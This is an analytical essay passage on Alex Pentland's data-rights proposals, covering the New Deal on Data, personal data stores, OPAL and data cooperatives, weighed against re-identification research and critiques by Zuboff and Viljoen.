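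The New York grocery stores are a better example. Pentland says his group's Covid-19 work showed that many people were catching the virus in the shops, so the policy changed and staff brought orders outside. The objection about goals is weak here, because nearly everyone wanted fewer infections and the experts only had to find out where they were happening. Closing schools would have been a harder case, because it would have set children's education against other people's safety. Pentland himself recognises a limit of this kind. He says South Korea's contact-tracing app would not work in most democracies, where people would object on privacy grounds, and that the problem is big national databases.

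Pentland's remedy is to use data unions to move control of data from the centre towards communities. This partly answers the objection about participation, and it would answer the one about goals if communities could also decide what to do with the data. But local control can't settle disputes between localities. The inner suburbs and the outer district might each control their own records and still have to share one transport budget.

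In his 2025 book, *Shared Wisdom*, Pentland moves closer to his critics' position. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents the book as a guide to designing technology around human nature, so that technology doesn't shape society. In *How to Build a Flourishing Society in the Age of AI*, Pentland attributes human progress to communities that learn, adapt and share what they know. MIT Media Lab's *How AI is helping us build better communities* describes AI's potential to support dialogue and decision-making. The models in *Social Physics* left out conscious thought, but Pentland now wants AI to help people deliberate. This is his best answer to the criticism about participation, because people who deliberate can give reasons and change the question being decided.

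How much it helps with goals depends on what happens afterwards. If residents of both districts met to discuss the commuting plans, with software to summarise their arguments, the woman who turned down the job could explain why, and somebody might then suggest an earlier bus. But if the transport department had already limited the choice to the junction or the express bus, and treated the summary as advice, the residents would only have given the department more data.

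## Pentland's answer through data rights and trust frameworks

Pentland was proposing safeguards for behavioural data five years before Carr reviewed his book. In a chapter for a World Economic Forum report, Pentland (2009), in *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, called for a "New Deal on Data" that would give people ownership-like rights over records about themselves. He took three rights from English common law:

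- People have a right to possess their data. A company should hold it as a Swiss bank holds an account, and the owner can take it out at any time.
- People have full control over how a company uses their data. Everything must be opt-in, with explanations in plain language and regular reminders that they can opt out.
- People have a right to dispose of their data or distribute it, so they can destroy it or move it elsewhere.

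He added a contrasting principle, that policy should also encourage the pooling of "massive amounts of anonymous data" for the common good, for instance to detect disease outbreaks early. Pentland told Berinato in *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibility* that he had chosen the name to recall the American New Deal because he wanted a similar reset.

By 2011 Pentland had narrowed the proposal. In his essay on society's "nervous system", he proposed giving individuals the right to own and control "a copy of the data about them", while companies would keep whatever they needed for legitimate operations. He thought private copies would be enough to create a market in personal data, much as land rights had created a market in land. Companies could accept this version more easily, but taking a copy would not remove the original data from their records.

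Pentland told DDI that the New Deal "led to what became GDPR in Europe", referring to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. *How to Create a Social Contract for the Digital World* (2019), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, also calls him a co-leader of discussions that led to it. Both accounts come from Pentland or his own institution. Some influence is possible, since he had been meeting EU regulators through the Forum before the European Commission proposed the regulation in 2012. The GDPR's rights to erase and move data resemble his proposal. But a 1995 EU directive had already given people rights to see and correct their records and to object to some uses. The GDPR also treats data protection as a fundamental right, not as property, and consent is only one of its six legal grounds for using data. Pentland was probably one of many contributors, and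 "led to" is too strong.

### Four purchases

Pooling anonymous data is safe only if the data stay anonymous. Researchers close to Pentland found that it could be easy to re-identify people, meaning to find out whom a record describes after names have been removed.

Pentland's student Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and others wrote the phone study, without Pentland as an author. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) used 15 months of location records for 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Blurring the records did little to protect anonymity, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Records ten times coarser would be only about a fifth less unique.

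Pentland did co-write the study of card payments. With him, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, examined three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Their measure, unicity, is the share of people whom a given number of known points singles out:

$$\varepsilon_p = \frac{\text{people whose records alone match } p \text{ known points}}{\text{all people in the data}}$$

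If you know that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September, and only one customer in the data did both, you can identify Scott and see everything else he bought. Four such points, each a shop and a date, singled out 90 percent of customers. The researchers then grouped the dates into 15-day periods and the shops into clusters of 350, and used only approximate prices. With this coarser data, four points singled out fewer than 15 percent of customers, but ten singled out more than 80 percent.

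Other privacy researchers thought this exaggerated the danger. In a letter that Science printed with *A new privacy debate* (2015), Daniel Barth-Jones and four colleagues pointed out that the study had not linked any records to names. They also noted that the study's 1.1 million people were only part of the country's population, so a customer who looked unique might match someone at another bank. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that a retailer with loyalty-card records could link records to names, and that an attacker might already know where the target banked.

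Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, criticized the way the card study had blurred its data, coarsening dates, places and prices separately, using ranges fixed in advance. They preferred *k*-anonymity, which groups similar records until each looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others, so an attacker has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right one. In a partly synthetic file of nearly 4 million Californian hospital patients, an attacker who knew all the identifying details could single out 75 percent of patients before this treatment and none afterwards. de Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, had replied to an earlier version of the comment that the hospital file was nothing like modern location data.

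I think de Montjoye and Pentland have the better of this for location data.

A hospital file has a handful of identifying columns, but months of phone records have one for almost every hour, and finding even one close match for each person means removing most of the detail. The objection about sample size is also weaker now. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolated from about a million people to 20 million and estimated that four points would still single out at least 73 percent, and five points 90 percent. Nobody has repeated the test on the card data, which the researchers did not release.

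These findings support Pentland's case for controlled queries. If removing names doesn't make a copy safe, it is better to keep the records where they are and let outsiders ask questions about them.

### One question to Alice's phone

A personal data store is a store, controlled by the individual, that holds their data and answers requests about it. With Pentland, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014), in *openPDS*, built one, along with a question-and-answer system called SafeAnswers. Suppose Alice wants a music app that suits its songs to what she is doing:

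1. Alice gives the app the address of her store. The store shows her which data the app wants to use and examples of the answers it would receive. If she agrees, the store installs a small program supplied by the app's developer.
2. When a song ends, the app asks the store what to play next.
3. The developer's program runs inside a sealed-off part of the store. It reads the motion and location data that Alice approved and works out that she is running.
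4. The program chooses a fast song. The store checks the answer and sends the app only the title.

The company never receives Alice's route, but it may still infer from a fast song at seven every morning that she goes for a morning run. De Montjoye and colleagues acknowledged that harmless answers can reveal sensitive information when combined, and that a dishonest app could ask too many questions or share answers with other apps. They suggested adding noise, refusing some queries and watching for sudden changes in an app's behaviour, but a refusal can itself reveal information.

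Personal data stores can also answer a question about a group without revealing anyone's individual answer. Suppose a shop wants to know how many of three users are nearby. Alice and Carol are, so each counts as 1, and Bob isn't, so he counts as 0. In one simple scheme, Alice and Bob agree on a secret number, 5, which Alice adds to her answer and Bob subtracts from his. Bob and Carol agree on another, 8, which Bob adds and Carol subtracts. The shop receives 6 from Alice, 3 from Bob and −7 from Carol. It learns little from each number separately, but they add up to the correct answer, 2.

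The two early trials were small. One monitored people with depression or post-traumatic stress, and a control group, for a month. The other gave personal data stores to 70 young parents in Trento, in partnership with Telecom Italia, Telefónica and a local research foundation. The trials gave some indication that people would accept the system, but couldn't show that it would withstand a determined attacker or attract millions of users.

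Open Algorithms, or OPAL, applies the same idea to data that companies already hold. Researchers send an algorithm to the data instead of getting a copy. For example, a researcher might ask a phone company how many people are in each district and get back only the totals. *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2018) calls for vetting each algorithm for privacy, fairness and bias first. Orange Labs' *OPAL reconciling open innovation and data security* describes a version in which the company keeps the data and decides which trusted parties may use it. This protects people from careless sharing, but it gives them much less control than a personal data store would.

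Alice's store therefore gives her something close to the possession described in the New Deal, while OPAL mostly serves the New Deal's principle about the common good.

### Contracts and cooperatives

Software can't stop a company from misusing an answer it has already received. Pentland's solution is a trust framework, which combines software with legal agreements that specify who may use data, for what purpose, and who is liable for misuse. In his 2011 essay, he proposed software that would track and audit the participants, backed by contract law with simple remedies. MIT IDE cites Estonia as a working example of part of this. Citizens there can see who has requested their records, and continuous audits track how officials use them.

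Most people have no time to manage hundreds of permissions, and one person has little bargaining power. In *Data Cooperatives*, Hardjono and Pentland (2019) addressed both problems by proposing member-owned bodies that manage their members' data and bargain over its use. A cooperative would have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to act in its members' interests. It would analyse their data internally and use what it learned to negotiate better services and discounts. Their model was the credit union, a bank owned by its customers.

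In 2011 Pentland wanted to make data an asset class, but his thinking later changed. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Sandy Pentland* (2019) reports that he and his co-authors wanted to replace an "individualized, asset-based understanding of data control" with collective rights and accountability.

Pentland now works at Stanford on Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents that are bound to serve their users. An AI agent is software that can carry out tasks such as shopping by itself, and a loyal one would owe its user a duty like the one a cooperative owes its members. It could handle data requests that the user would never get round to reading. But it would need to know a great deal about the user to do this well, so the user would have more to lose if the agent didn't act in their interest.

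### Will companies give up the data?

In Rough Type, Carr writes that he finds it hard to imagine internet companies agreeing to give up ownership of data that their profits depend on. Pentland had already written in 2011 that it would take either extensive regulation or audited markets to "entice owners to give up the data they hold", and he preferred markets.

So far, regulation has done more. Under the GDPR's right to portability, people in the EU can get the data they have provided to a company in machine-readable form and take it elsewhere. The right covers only data that a company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, and it generally excludes what the company has inferred. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users continuous access to their data, and since September 2025 its Data Act has given users of connected products, such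 as cars, rights to the data they generate. California also has a portability right. Carr was right about ownership, because companies have had to hand over copies but keep the originals and whatever they have learned from them.

Cooperatives could make these rights more useful. In an MIT Sloan article, Pentland gives the example of a hospital that makes it difficult for patients to get their medical records. The hospital would find it harder to put off a cooperative asking for 10,000 records at once. The EU's Data Governance Act, which took effect in 2023, recognised data cooperatives and set rules for intermediaries, including a ban on using the data they handle for their own purposes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making registration voluntary for intermediaries, which would reduce their paperwork but weaken official oversight.

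Few cooperatives are in a position to use these rules. Public Seminar's *Data cooperatives for pandemic times* describes Salus, founded in Barcelona in 2017 to share health data for research, and MIDATA, a health data cooperative started in 2015. Asked in Oliver Wyman Forum's *The Data Economy We Need* in 2021 whether there were successful examples, Pentland answered "not really", though he saw a lot of activity. The survey *Data Cooperatives* (2025) still lists scale, coordination and member engagement among the main difficulties. Pentland hoped American credit unions would take up the idea because they have about 100 million members, but MIT Sloan reported that it had not yet caught on with them. A cooperative with a few thousand members can help medical research but is too small to make Google negotiate.

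### Data that should not exist

Zuboff's objection would remain even if companies gave people all their data. In *Caveat Usor*, she traces the original wrong to companies' decision to treat private experience as free raw material. She thinks people have a prior right to decide who may know about their lives, and that privacy follows from it. In a 2019 interview with the journalist John Naughton, she asked what the point was of owning data that should never have existed, and compared data ownership to negotiating a child labourer's hours instead of opposing child labour.

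The New Deal partly answers her objection, because it makes data collection opt-in and lets people destroy their data. Alice could refuse to have her location recorded at all. But a market in data gives people a reason to record more of their lives, and those who need the money most would find it hardest to refuse. Pentland's wish for a "liquid, dynamic new asset class" adds to this worry.

Data cooperatives could do better here than individual owners. Pentland often compares them to labour unions, which campaigned for laws against child labour as well as for higher wages. A cooperative could likewise refuse to deal in some kinds of data, such as recordings of tone of voice at work, though it would be less likely to do so if its income depended on that data.

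### What Dana's friends reveal

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in her relational theory of data that information about one person is valuable largely because it reveals things about others. Individual consent can't deal with what a person's data reveals about other people.

A lender has phone and payment records from 300 customers, all of whom agreed to share them. Sixty of these customers mostly spend time with people who repay loans late:

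| Customers' friends | Customers | Repaid late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repay late | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Mostly repay on time | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| All | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Dana applies for a loan and shares no data. With no other information, the lender would put her risk of repaying late at 20 percent. But several of the 300 customers have her in their call records, and most of them repaid late, so the lender raises its estimate to 60 percent. Dana may never have missed a payment, and four in ten people in her position repay on time. Everyone whose data the lender used consented, and Dana has no record of her own to withdraw.

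Real data contain this kind of information. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* found that the movements of a person's acquaintances could provide up to 94 percent of the predictability of that person's movements. Even the movements of strangers who visited the same places at similar times could provide up to 85 percent. These are upper limits, but they fit Pentland's claim that people resemble the company they keep. He also came to share part of Viljoen's premise, writing in the slides for Pentland (2020), in *Building a Trustworthy Economy*, that data are "only valuable in aggregate".

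A cooperative could protect its members by refusing to let lenders use friends' records. But if Dana isn't a member, the cooperative owes her no duty. Its members might even get cheaper loans by helping the lender identify people like her. A larger cooperative would also know more about outsiders. Dana needs a law that limits what lenders may do with inferences, whoever supplied the data.

### Tuning with permission

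Control over data also does little to limit what people do with the answers. Suppose an exercise app queries Bob's data store for the friend he is most likely to persuade to go for a run, and the store returns Alice's name. This is a modest request by the standards of SafeAnswers, because Bob has approved the question and the answer reveals none of his calls or movements. The app can now pay Bob, without telling Alice, whenever he gets her to go running. That leaves her in much the same position as the eToro traders.

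A trust framework could help if it restricted purposes as well as access. It could forbid anyone to use an answer to influence a third person without that person's agreement, and auditors could check for payments like Bob's. The three rights in the New Deal don't require such a rule, and OPAL's checks for privacy and bias might not catch the problem, because a query can pass both and still help someone find out whom to pressure.

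Cooperatives are the most promising part of Pentland's answer, because members could vote on whether to allow tuning. But a cooperative that studies its members' well-being might also decide to improve it, perhaps by giving coupons to the members whom others tend to follow. A member who disliked the scheme could leave and take her records with her, but it could still influence her through the friends she follows, who would still get the coupons.
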